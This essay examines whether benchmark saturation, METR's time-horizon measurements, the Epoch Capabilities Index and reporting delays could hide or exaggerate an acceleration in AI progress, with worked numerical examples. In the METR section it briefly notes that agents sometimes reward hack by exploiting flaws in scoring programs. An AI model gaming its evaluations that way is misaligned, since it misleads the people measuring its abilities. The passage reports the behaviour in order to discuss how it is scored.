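$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study classes as high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. An index of 0.7 means the fifth-best model trails the best by only about 0.6 standard errors.

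The share of about half depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They use the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself, so that a few benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions don't dominate the results. A 400-question test then counts as if it had 20 questions. If its top five scores run from 90% down to 85%, the index is about 0.8, or "high". With all 400 questions, the index falls to about 0.01, and an ordinary significance test would find a difference between the first and fifth models. When they switched to the full number of questions across their data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. But the ranking of benchmarks from most to least saturated barely changed (correlation 0.92), so their comparisons between benchmarks are more reliable than the share of about half.

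Age and size predicted saturation most consistently when all the features were analysed together. Among benchmarks up to two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years, though this trend is not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated, but part of this result follows from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error.

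Keeping the test questions secret made no measurable difference, which is surprising if models saturate tests mainly by memorising leaked answers. But only eight of the 60 benchmarks were private, so a moderate benefit could have been missed. Using open-ended answers instead of multiple choice didn't help either. Tests written by experts held up better than crowdsourced ones of a similar age. Multilingual tests also looked more durable, but they were 16 months younger on average, which probably explains most of their advantage.

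These results are partly too pessimistic about detecting acceleration. Akhtar and colleagues ask whether a benchmark can separate the best models available at one time, while a trend chart has to separate this year's best model from last year's. If five companies have equally good models that improve together, Akhtar and colleagues would count the benchmark as saturated or stagnated, but its top score could still show a change of pace. Their method also takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so the index alone can't distinguish a test that models have nearly completed from one on which they are all stuck at 30%. The second kind may become informative again when developers find a better training method.

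Coding tests can also have faulty grading. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the problems models often fail on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, have automatic checks that reject working solutions. Scores on this benchmark can level off because of these checks, whether or not coding ability does.

### Running out of long tasks

A time horizon has no maximum, but METR can estimate it reliably only if the model fails enough of the test tasks. On an ordinary benchmark, the best models' scores bunch together near the top. When a model fails too few tasks, METR's estimate instead becomes imprecise because the data no longer set an upper limit on it.

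Suppose a suite's longest tasks are ten that take 16 hours each, and a model's log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length. If the model completes seven of the ten, its 50% horizon is about 43 hours. If it completes eight, its horizon is 79 hours, and if it completes all ten, these tasks set no upper limit on its horizon. METR's fit also uses shorter tasks, which makes it steadier, but it has the same problem.

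In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. A few weeks later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger suite as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, completed some of the hardest tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14 and a half hours to something like eight or 20. The difference between eight and 20 hours is 1.3 doublings, as much as the whole advance from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 in METR's published estimates.

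The published interval for Opus 4.6 is wider still, at 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of about 12 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had an estimated horizon of 4.9 hours. If we treat that figure as exact, the interval for Opus 4.6 means the horizon could be doubling as slowly as every 21 months or as fast as every three weeks. The true range is probably somewhat narrower, because METR tested both models on many of the same tasks and some errors cancel out, but it would still include both a slowdown and a large speed-up.

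When a model's horizon is near the top of the suite, it also becomes important how METR scores cheating. Agents sometimes reward hack, which means they earn the points without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR searches for such runs, and human reviewers decide how to score them. Suppose the model in the imaginary suite completed eight of the ten longest tasks, one of them by cheating. Its horizon is 79 hours if the cheating counts as success, 43 hours if it counts as failure, and 68 hours if METR drops the task. The same decision would make much less difference if the horizon were in the middle of the suite, with many tasks on both sides of the 50% point.

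### Why "at least 16 hours" settles little

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

A lower bound can demonstrate acceleration only if it is above the old trend's prediction. If the horizon was 12 hours in February and doubled every four months, it would reach 17 hours in April and 20 hours in May. The bound of 16 hours is below both, so the result fits a trend that had slowed slightly. It also fits a true horizon of 100 hours, which would be an enormous acceleration. Ruling out acceleration would require an upper bound, which we can't get from a model that completes nearly every task.

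The problem gets worse with later models if the tasks stay the same. By October the four-month trend would predict a horizon of 48 hours, but models with horizons of 48 and 500 hours would both score "at least 16". A chart of these lower bounds would go flat. Guesses now vary widely. *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, gives a measured horizon of 17 hours for April 2026 and adds that other studies suggest 17 weeks or more. With 40-hour weeks, that is 40 times as long, or more than five doublings.

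In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus rejects the idea that Mythos broke the chart. He argues that the ceiling exists only because METR asks for 50% success, and that its tasks leave plenty of room at 80% or 95%. He has a good point about 80%. With the slope assumed above, a model's 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon, so if horizons double every four months, an 80% chart would remain usable for about nine months longer.

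Faulty questions become a problem again when the horizon is measured at a higher success rate. If 2% of the tasks are broken, no model can reach 99% success at any task length, so every model's 99% horizon is zero. METR also says that it would need many more tasks to measure such a horizon, and that these would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time.

### Uneven steps and uncertain human times

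METR's tasks can also distort the trend below the ceiling. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human takes. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks barely get harder for AI as they get longer. Outside that range, METR's assumption is nearly right. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

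This bears on whether the faster trend since 2024 is an artefact. By Lee's figures, the best models' horizon rose from 4 minutes in March 2023 to 40 minutes in December 2024, mostly through the easy stretch, and then to 12 hours in February 2026. It doubled about every six months in the first period and every three to four months in the second. If the earlier doublings were also easier, ability sped up more than the horizon did. The comparison uses only three models, but even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 gives a doubling time of under five months for the second period. However, the scale alone could explain a burst of progress within the easy stretch during 2024.

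The human completion times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis but treated these times as uncertain estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the spread between human testers would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

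An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line. One possible cause, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test, is that stronger testers did the harder tasks. Their times would then be shorter than a typical professional's, and METR would underestimate the newest models the most. Cotra also notes that METR has to guess the human time more often for long tasks, so a recent speed-up would have to appear in the part of the chart where the times are least reliable.

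### Longer tasks in November 2026

The obvious remedy is adding longer tasks, but they are expensive. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR would also have to find experienced programmers who are free for a month. Each doubling of the horizon doubles the cost, and the faster models improve, the sooner METR needs the next set of tasks.

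METR published an updated chart on 20 November 2026 alongside Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update includes tasks estimated to take humans much longer, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. This makes a stall above the old ceiling unlikely, but the pace could still have changed moderately, because doubling every five months and doubling every three months are both exponential.

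METR also added tasks that require judgment. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. The models are at the floor of this test, so they could improve a great deal before their first success. Once useful designs start to appear, the score may rise quickly even if the models are improving no faster than before.

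## Can joining many tests into one index straighten an accelerating trend?

An index can hide a speed-up if its newer tests cover a wider range of ability than its older ones and the calculation doesn't adjust for the difference. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does adjust for it. How well the adjustment works depends on how many models have taken both the old and the new tests, and on whether the same shape of curve relates score to ability on every test, as the index assumes.

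### How the ECI links its tests

The ECI uses item response theory, a statistical framework that educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The theory is normally applied to each student's answer to each question, but Ho and colleagues applied it to whole benchmarks because question-level results are missing for many of them. The roughly 16,000 questions of MMLU therefore enter the calculation as a single score per model.

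They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered a little under a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three scores or fewer. From the rest, they used the S-shaped curve described earlier to estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty and a discrimination for each benchmark.

Models that have taken two tests make it possible to place both tests on the same scale. Suppose model A takes only an easy test and scores 50%. Model B takes both tests and scores 88% on the easy one and 27% on a hard one. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 73%. If both tests have a discrimination of 1, the curve puts B two units above A, the hard test one unit above B, and C one unit above the hard test. C is therefore four units above A, even though they never took the same test.

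One shared model is enough here only because we assumed how discriminating each test is. To estimate this, we need at least two shared models. If one model leads the other by one unit of log-odds on the easy test and by two on the hard test, the hard test is twice as discriminating.

Ho and colleagues' program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every discrimination at 1. It then adjusts them together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. It doesn't use release dates, so a steady rise in ability is not built into the fit.

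The scores alone don't determine the ability scale's zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every discrimination. Ho and colleagues set the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. A one-unit gain in ability then multiplies a model's odds of success on WinoGrande by about 2.7. Using other benchmarks as the anchor barely changed the estimates.

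They also added a small penalty on large estimates, called regularisation, to stop sparse data from producing absurd values. For example, if every model scored zero on a new test, an infinite difficulty would fit the scores best. But the penalty also shrinks estimates that should be large, including the discriminations of tests that separate models sharply.

The live index keeps the same curve but now uses a Bayesian fit, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The fit produces a range of plausible values for each model's ability, and Epoch publishes the average with a 90% interval. Epoch makes the difficulties sum to zero and the discriminations have a geometric mean of 1, then rescales the results so that its two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, keep their fixed scores. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so tests that are too easy for it don't count towards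 the minimum.

The new fit also gives errors more weight near 0% and 100%, where scores should vary less by chance. A five-point error at an expected score of 95% counts about as much as an 11-point error at 50%, whereas the original method gave errors of the same size equal weight. The live index can therefore draw more information from nearly saturated tests, but faulty questions that it doesn't account for can also distort it more.

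### When newer tests cover a wider range

Tests of the same difficulty can cover very different ranges of capability. Epoch gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but a model must gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. If the best models gain 14 points a year, that would take them two and a half years on WeirdML and about 11 months on ARC-AGI.

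Lewis describes how benchmark design could conceal an acceleration. If AI progress speeds up and designers respond with harder tests that each span a wider range of ability, scores on the new tests could rise at the same rate as scores on the old ones did.

In the table, ability rises by one unit a year until year 3 and by two units a year after that. The old test has a discrimination of 1 and the new test has a discrimination of 0.5. The last column shows an index that links the tests through the year-3 model and treats them as equally discriminating.

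| Year | Ability | Score on old test | Score on new test | Index that treats the tests alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18% | | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 38% | | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 62% | 12% | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 82% | 18% | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 97% | 38% | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | | 62% | 5 |
| 6 | 9 | | 82% | 6 |

Scores on each test take three years to go from 18% to 82%, and the index rises in a perfectly straight line even though the pace has doubled.

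A fit like the ECI's would detect it by using more than one model that took both tests. Between years 2 and 3, the log-odds of success rise by 1 on the old test and by 0.5 on the new one. The new test must therefore be half as discriminating, so each later gain of one unit of log-odds on the new test represents two units of ability. With this correction, the index recovers the doubling exactly.

The correction depends on the difference between 12% and 18%, two scores near the bottom of the new test. If that test has 100 questions, the estimated discrimination of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.4, so we couldn't tell a wide test from an ordinary one. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.13. More shared models would help too, but most older models score near the floor on a new and difficult test. Ho and colleagues found that this made their estimates least certain for the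 newest benchmarks, and that they had probably overestimated the difficulty of those benchmarks.

New models can also lack scores on old tests. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab rebuilt the index with a larger set of benchmarks in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), but had scores for only 6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Eight of the older question-answering benchmarks had last been run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, and the lab found no results on them for any current frontier model. The oldest tests and the newest models are therefore connected only through chains of other models and tests, and an error in one link shifts all the estimates beyond it.

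### One curve for every test

Even with unlimited data, the correction needs an assumption. Let C be ability, and suppose that each benchmark b has its own rising curve:

$$\text{score} = f_b(C)$$

Now take any rising function g and define a new ability scale, C′ = g(C). The scores are then

$$\text{score} = f_b\big(g^{-1}(C')\big)$$

which is another set of rising curves that predicts exactly the same scores. If we let the curves take any shape, we can choose g to straighten any bend.

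In the example above, g would leave abilities up to 3 unchanged and halve every gain beyond that, so ability would rise by one unit every year. But the old test's curve would suddenly become twice as steep at 82%, and the new test's curve at 18%. The ECI rules this out because it gives every benchmark the same symmetrical S-shaped curve, moved along the ability scale and stretched or squeezed as needed.

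Lewis doubts that real benchmarks are so uniform. The assumption implies, for instance, that on every benchmark, raising the score from 27% to 50% takes as much additional ability as raising it from 73% to 88%. A benchmark would break this rule if its last few questions were exceptionally hard, or if it had a cluster of similar questions in the middle.

Mokken scaling drops the assumption about shape and requires only that scores never fall as ability rises. We could use it to rank the seven models in the table, but the gaps between them would have no fixed size, so we could not determine whether progress had doubled in speed.

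The Rasch model is a stricter option. It gives all tests the same discrimination, so one unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on each of them. Widening tests couldn't hide an acceleration, because they wouldn't fit the model. But Epoch would have to build or select benchmarks that do fit, and its existing ones differ too much in discrimination.

Ho and colleagues tested how much the curve's shape affects the fit by replacing the S-curve with a clipped line, on which the score rises linearly with ability between flat stretches at 0% and 100%. The two fit the scores almost equally well, with an R² of 0.864 for the S-curve and 0.868 for the clipped line. Lewis attributes this to noisy data near the extremes, which means that almost any curve that is roughly straight in the middle would fit about as well.

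Two curves that fit equally well can still lead to different conclusions about acceleration. For example, we can apply the clipped line to the table, where the true rate of progress doubles. Between years 2 and 3, the score rises by about 20 points on the old test and 6 on the new one. The new test then looks about a third as discriminating as the old one, and later progress looks about three times as fast as earlier progress. Between years 3 and 4, the score rises by 15 points on the old test and 20 on the new one. Based on this pair of models, the new test looks more discriminating than the old one, and progress seems to have slowed by about a fifth.

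The example is an unusually hard case because it has only two tests, which overlap only near their limits. With dozens of tests, a model near the top of one will be in the middle of another, and many of these errors should cancel. But Ho and colleagues reported only how well the clipped line fits, not whether the 1.95-times speed-up they found in April 2024 still appears after the change of curve.

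Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem for the overall picture. To show this, he replaced each model's ECI score with its rank, which discards the sizes of the gaps between models, and found a correlation of about 0.97 between scores and ranks. This is reassuring about the general upward trend, but it doesn't rule out a change in pace. In the table above, ability has a correlation of 0.99 with rank even though its pace doubles halfway through.

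Educational testers have the same difficulty with vertical scaling, which links tests for different school years to track how much pupils improve. According to Lewis, some methods make growth appear to slow as pupils get older, others make it appear to speed up, and there is little evidence for choosing between them.

Suppose the average nine-year-old does better in mathematics than 69% of eight-year-olds, and the average ten-year-old does better than 66% of nine-year-olds. If ability follows a bell curve at each age, the first gain is 0.50 standard deviations of the eight-year-olds' ability, and the second is 0.41 standard deviations of the nine-year-olds'. If eight- and nine-year-olds are equally spread out, growth has slowed by about a sixth. If the nine-year-olds are 1.3 times as spread out, the second gain is 0.54 of the eight-year-olds' standard deviations, and growth has sped up. The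 trend in an AI index depends on the discrimination of each test in the same way that growth here depends on the spread of each age group.

School testers usually have much better data than the ECI uses. A question bank may contain hundreds of items, each answered by thousands of pupils. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models in the ECI, with each benchmark reduced to one item. In *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem*, Vaintrob suspects that such indices are attempts to get more signal out of benchmarks than benchmarks can give.

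### Benchmarks that change with the models

Benchmark designers choose a difficulty that will separate today's best models and the ones expected soon, so the tests change in response to the models they measure. Lewis worries that part of the ECI's trend reflects this process.

He gives ranking as an extreme example. A chart of the top rank goes up by one place if a company releases one vastly better model at the end of the year, but by 100 if the company releases 100 small improvements on the way to the same model. The ECI avoids this problem by estimating the size of the gaps between models, but its estimates still depend on which tests people have built.

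A field's weight in the index also depends on how many tests cover it. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though models would answer the same questions. If researchers publish five new reasoning benchmarks and one new test of general knowledge, reasoning gains influence without anyone deciding that it should.

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, Epoch tries to choose benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and unsaturated. When a reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* asked how the index would cope once today's tests are saturated, Epoch's team replied that it already included saturated benchmarks such as MMLU and WinoGrande, and that it planned to hold the scores of the two anchor models roughly constant as new tests were added. Holding the anchors fixed keeps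 the numbers in a familiar range, but it can't guarantee that a ten-point gain above 150 represents the same improvement as a ten-point gain below it.

### Did new reasoning tests produce the 2024 upturn?

A drift in the tests can exaggerate a change of pace as well as hide one. Lewis suspects this happened in 2024, when the ECI and METR's time horizon both began to rise faster. At about the same time as developers were moving to reasoning models, researchers published many benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the work that reasoning models do best.

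If models gain three units a year in reasoning and one in general knowledge, a set of old tests that gives reasoning a quarter of the weight will show a combined gain of 1.5 units a year. A set of new tests that gives reasoning three quarters of the weight will show a gain of 2.5. An index that simply switched from the old set to the new one would start rising two thirds faster, even though neither skill improved any faster than before.

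The ECI should prevent this spurious upturn. Results from models that have taken both kinds of test would show that the new tests are more discriminating, so the ECI would count each gain in log-odds on them as a smaller gain in ability. The upturn appears only if the fit corrects for this too weakly, for example because few models have taken both kinds of test or because regularisation shrinks the discriminations.

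Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as discriminating as earlier ones in the index's fit, and about twice as discriminating when he switched off regularisation. Such a difference could conceal an acceleration only if the newer tests were less discriminating. If the ECI corrects too weakly for the difference Lewis found, its published line exaggerates the acceleration.

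As a rough estimate, if the new tests are twice as discriminating but the fit treats them as only 1.5 times as discriminating, it overstates later progress by a third relative to earlier progress. Dividing Ho and colleagues' slope ratio of 1.95 by 1.33 to correct for this leaves about 1.5. This estimate combines figures from different versions of the index, and the fit without regularisation is noisier, so its higher number isn't necessarily more accurate. But the estimate suggests that regularisation alone didn't create the upturn.

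Lewis calls his case far from conclusive. We would expect the rise in discrimination if the index had a distorted scale, but also if the new benchmarks really were more discriminating and the ECI had corrected for this properly. He also offers a simpler explanation. Most of the models in the data are fairly recent, so very easy and very hard benchmarks have few scores or have most of their scores near the ceiling or the floor, which may make their estimated discriminations low. Many of the easy benchmarks are old, which would make newer benchmarks look more discriminating on average.

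Epoch's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering seem to partly check the mixture of skills. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes how each index takes the difficulty and discrimination of its tests from the general index, then estimates the models' abilities again from those tests alone. If a model scores higher in mathematics than in general, say 160 against 155, this can show that its developer has concentrated on mathematics. But any error in the general index's discriminations carries over to the separate indices.

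### The seam in METR's tasks

METR's time horizon also joins two sets of tasks, the short Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) and the longer Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks (HCAST). Lewis suspects that the 2024 upturn comes from models moving from one set to the other.

The longer tasks may be more discriminating because they consist of many steps. If a model's reliability on a single step rises from 90% to 95%, its log-odds of success on that step rise by 0.75. On a task with ten independent steps, its success rate rises from 35% to 60%, or by 1.03 in log-odds. With 20 steps, it rises from 12% to 36%, or by 1.40. The same improvement therefore raises the log-odds of success 1.4 to 1.9 times as much on these tasks as on a single step. METR estimates the 2024 speed-up at a factor of 1.75, so this effect could be large enough to matter.

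Lewis has some evidence that the two sets behave differently. METR's fitted curve predicts more success on short tasks than models have, and the trend is steeper when calculated from HCAST tasks alone. He also changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes in the data. Its 50% time horizon fell by about 25%, when it should have stayed the same or risen.

This odd result comes from fitting one curve to both sets. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve decline gently. Without those failures, the curve can match the sharper decline on long tasks, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. But the model's horizon at a higher success rate, such as 80%, goes up.

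The experiment shows that the short tasks can distort an individual estimate, but not that they caused the upturn. Showing that would require the bend to disappear when we use only the HCAST tasks, and a steeper overall trend can still have a bend. The seam could also explain only one change of pace. Any further speed-up after the best models had progressed beyond the short tasks would need another cause.

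### Checks from other data

In one check of their index's stability, Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times, each time with some of the benchmarks randomly removed. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the original 0.55, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64, so no small group of benchmarks determines the average pace. The check is weaker evidence about whether the trend bends, because the random subsets would still contain the same general shift from older tests to newer ones.

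Their main analysis used only data from 2023 onwards. As a more direct test, they added about 100 scores from earlier years and still found a speed-up of about 1.7 times in mid-2024. However, the estimates for early models are unreliable, and the added data do not strengthen the link between old tests and today's models.

They also checked whether developers had inflated the index by training for popular benchmarks. They compared benchmarks from 2024 and later that leading labs had reported in their own publications with benchmarks the labs hadn't reported. Models appeared only 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, or two to three months of progress, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This test compared capability levels rather than trends, so it can't exclude a gradual increase in tuning for benchmarks.

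The mathematics index from Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis is better evidence against a shift in subject matter as the cause of the acceleration. An influx of coding benchmarks can't affect this index, but it still accelerated. It also uses answers to individual questions from several mathematics tests, so splitting a test in two would not change that test's weight. However, its tests became harder over time, and it relies on the same S-shaped curve, so a mismatch in discrimination remains possible.

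WeirdML, the one index that didn't speed up, fits both accounts. Labs may have trained their models less for its unusual conditions, or the other indices may have sped up because their tests shifted towards tasks that reasoning models are good at, as Lewis's argument implies.

Epoch also has a reasonable case for its curve. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shape as models grow and over time, and the fit predicts most scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues report an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Epoch also plots each benchmark's curve over the actual results, so readers can look for benchmarks that don't follow it. But predicting scores well supports the curve mainly in its middle, where most alternative curves would predict the same scores.

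Ho and colleagues' simulations don't test the concealment argument either. The researchers checked whether their method could detect a sudden acceleration in the progress of artificial models. The simulated benchmarks became steadily harder over time but didn't cover wider or narrower ranges. A useful extension would let discrimination drift and give some tests a different curve from the one the fit assumes.

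Joining tests has an advantage over reading them separately. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard to measure how reliably performance rises with model size. With ordinary benchmark scores, the reliability of this slope was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the slope varied greatly between benchmarks and groups of models. With an underlying general ability estimated from all the tests, it was 0.97. The study looked at growth with size, not over time, but the result suggests that a well-built index can remove much of the noise that would obscure a trend.

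They also found that a general ability plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted unseen answers better than a general ability alone. Researchers disagree about how many abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* lists studies that found one, two and three, and attributes the disagreement partly to the changing set of models that researchers test. Epoch's own analysis found two. The second distinguishes models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

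A single index can dilute a speed-up when abilities improve at different rates, even if its scale is perfect. Suppose an index gives equal weight to four skills that have all been improving at the same pace. If one of them doubles its pace, the index speeds up by only 25%.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives a possible example. Its four abilities are abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests, and together they predicted left-out scores much better than a single general ability did. Progress on the practical tasks seems to have accelerated with the latest releases, while the lab reports only that progress on the puzzles and science tests isn't slowing. The evidence is thin, because repeated runs produced inconsistent versions of the four abilities until the lab added two assumptions. One is that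 each new release in a model family should improve on the last in proportion to the time between them, which would tend to smooth out a real change of pace where scores are scarce.

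## How do delays in measurement hide a change of pace?

Even a perfectly scaled index can only include models that someone has tested. Months may pass between when a model first works inside a company and when its score appears on a public chart, and the model's effects on the economy take longer still. If these delays stay constant, a speed-up appears on the chart late but at full size. If they grow, the chart can keep rising at its old rate, or flatten, while progress gets faster.

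### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists who study business cycles, the alternation of growth and recession, have worked with late signals since the early twentieth century. *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators* explains how they sort indicators by timing. A leading indicator generally turns before the economy as a whole, a coincident indicator turns with it, and a lagging indicator turns after it. Building permits tend to lead because builders need them before starting work. Employment, production, income and sales roughly coincide with the cycle. The average length of unemployment lags because it often keeps rising after a recovery has begun.

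An indicator is leading or lagging only relative to a target. The Conference Board's *How Are Business Cycles Measured?* (2022) describes an index of coincident indicators, which is the target for the organisation's leading index. In AI, a public benchmark score lags behind research inside the companies but leads the effects on the economy.

Coincident indicators can also show a turning point late. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) decides when recessions begin and end. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* (2008) still gave March 2001 as the latest peak of the economy. Almost eleven months later, NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) placed a new peak in December 2007, which means the recession had already begun when the January statement appeared.

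The committee had conflicting evidence. Payroll employment had fallen every month since December 2007, but gross domestic product (GDP) rose slightly in the first quarter of 2008 and again in the second. Other series peaked at different times between November 2007 and June 2008. NBER's definition also requires a recession to last more than a few months, so nobody could have confirmed one in its first weeks, even with perfect data.

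A delay of a year is not unusual, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* (2008). NBER did not officially recognise the recovery that began in March 1991 until December 1992, 21 months later (Orphanides, *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, 1997, in a footnote).

Acceleration should be harder to recognise than a recession, because the indicator rises both before and after the change. The 2024 speed-up in AI is an example. Ho and colleagues date it to April 2024. Todd recalls in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that people were saying at the time that pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model) was hitting a wall. METR suggested in 2025 that its trend might have sped up. Epoch AI published stronger evidence in April 2026, two years after the estimated change.

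### Decisions based on data that later change

Early figures are often wrong as well as incomplete. Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the US Federal Reserve, compared the data officials had when they set interest rates with later versions of it. He used the Taylor rule, a formula that recommends an interest rate based on inflation and the output gap. The output gap is the difference between what the economy produces and what it could sustainably produce.

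For each quarter from 1987 to 1992, Orphanides calculated the interest rate the rule recommended, then recalculated it with the data available a year later. The revisions had a standard deviation of 0.67 percentage points, and the largest was 1.7 points. Quarterly changes in the actual interest rate were typically smaller than these revisions, with a standard deviation of 0.54 points. An official who followed the rule exactly could therefore seem, a year later, to have ignored it.

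A closer parallel is the slowdown in US productivity growth in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Officials were slow to recognise it and overestimated how much the economy could produce. Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation*, found that until mid-1979 officials believed output was on average 4.9 percentage points further below its potential than later data suggest. They kept interest rates low to close a gap that mostly did not exist. He estimates that, with this error, a policy aimed at 2% inflation would have pushed inflation above 6%.

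The size of the error depends on how we estimate potential output afterwards, and Orphanides used a smooth curve fitted to data up to 1995. He also accepts that the energy crisis and other shocks contributed to the decade's problems. But the error followed the pattern we would expect if people kept extrapolating an old trend after it had changed. It grew until about 1975, then shrank slowly as officials learned of the change.

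AI indicators also change after publication. Epoch, for example, refits its whole index when new results arrive. To judge whether a forecaster in, say, mid-2024 should have noticed a speed-up, we would need the chart as it stood then, because today's version includes results that nobody had at the time.

### Counting cases before the reports arrive

If a delay follows a stable pattern, we can correct for it. Epidemiologists call this nowcasting, or estimating the present from incomplete reports. Their charts usually count cases by the date of the test or the first symptoms, and many recent cases haven't been reported yet. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can make an epidemic seem to decline when it isn't. The simplest correction is to divide the number of cases reported so far by the share that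 has usually been reported by then. If four cases have been reported and 40% normally are by this stage, the final count should be about ten.

In September 2020, reporting delays made a surge of infections in New York City look like a collapse. On 26 September, the city's data included 456 people who had tested positive on 21 September but only 11 who had tested positive on 26 September itself. Harris (2022), in *Timely epidemic monitoring in the presence of reporting delays*, estimated from earlier updates that 87% of cases reached the city's data within five days. Dividing 456 by 0.87 gives 524 cases for 21 September, close to the 513 eventually reported. His corrected figures showed that the surge had continued for at least two more days.

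Harris' method relies on the delays staying roughly the same. They were stable during the weeks he studied, but they had lengthened between March and June 2020 and shortened afterwards. Suppose daily cases rise from 500 to 600 and the surge overloads laboratories, so that only 70% of results arrive within five days. The city would then have 420 cases on record, and dividing by the old share of 87% would give an estimate of 483. The 20% rise would look like a slight fall.

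The choice of date can also distort the apparent pace. A health department that counts cases by the day it receives the results never has to revise old figures, but a laboratory that sends results in batches can create an artificial surge. Charts of AI progress have the same weakness because they usually plot models by release date. A company that releases several months of improvements at once produces a jump in the chart, even if its research advanced steadily.

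### When the delay changes

We can calculate how a changing delay affects a trend. Let I(t) be the internal frontier, the ability of the best model that exists inside a company at time t, and let P(t) be the public frontier, the ability of the best released model. The delay L(t) is the time since the internal frontier first reached today's public level. Then

$$P(t) = I(t - L(t))$$

and by the chain rule, the public frontier rises at the rate

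$$P'(t) = I'(t - L(t))\,(1 - L'(t))$$

Here I′ is the rate of internal progress at the earlier date, when the internal frontier was where the public frontier is now. L′ is the rate at which the delay grows, so if the delay lengthens by half a year every year, L′ is 0.5.

With a constant delay, L′ is zero, so the public frontier repeats the internal one after L years, including any acceleration. A growing delay multiplies the slope by a number below one. To hide a speed-up by a factor of k completely, the delay has to grow at the rate

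$$L' = 1 - \frac{1}{k}$$

Hiding a doubling requires half a year of extra delay per year, and hiding a 50% speed-up requires four months.

Suppose internal progress doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, and on the same day the delay, initially four months, starts growing by six months a year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports similar progress rates in Anthropic's estimates for its own index, which rise from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the trend changes at Claude Opus 4.5.

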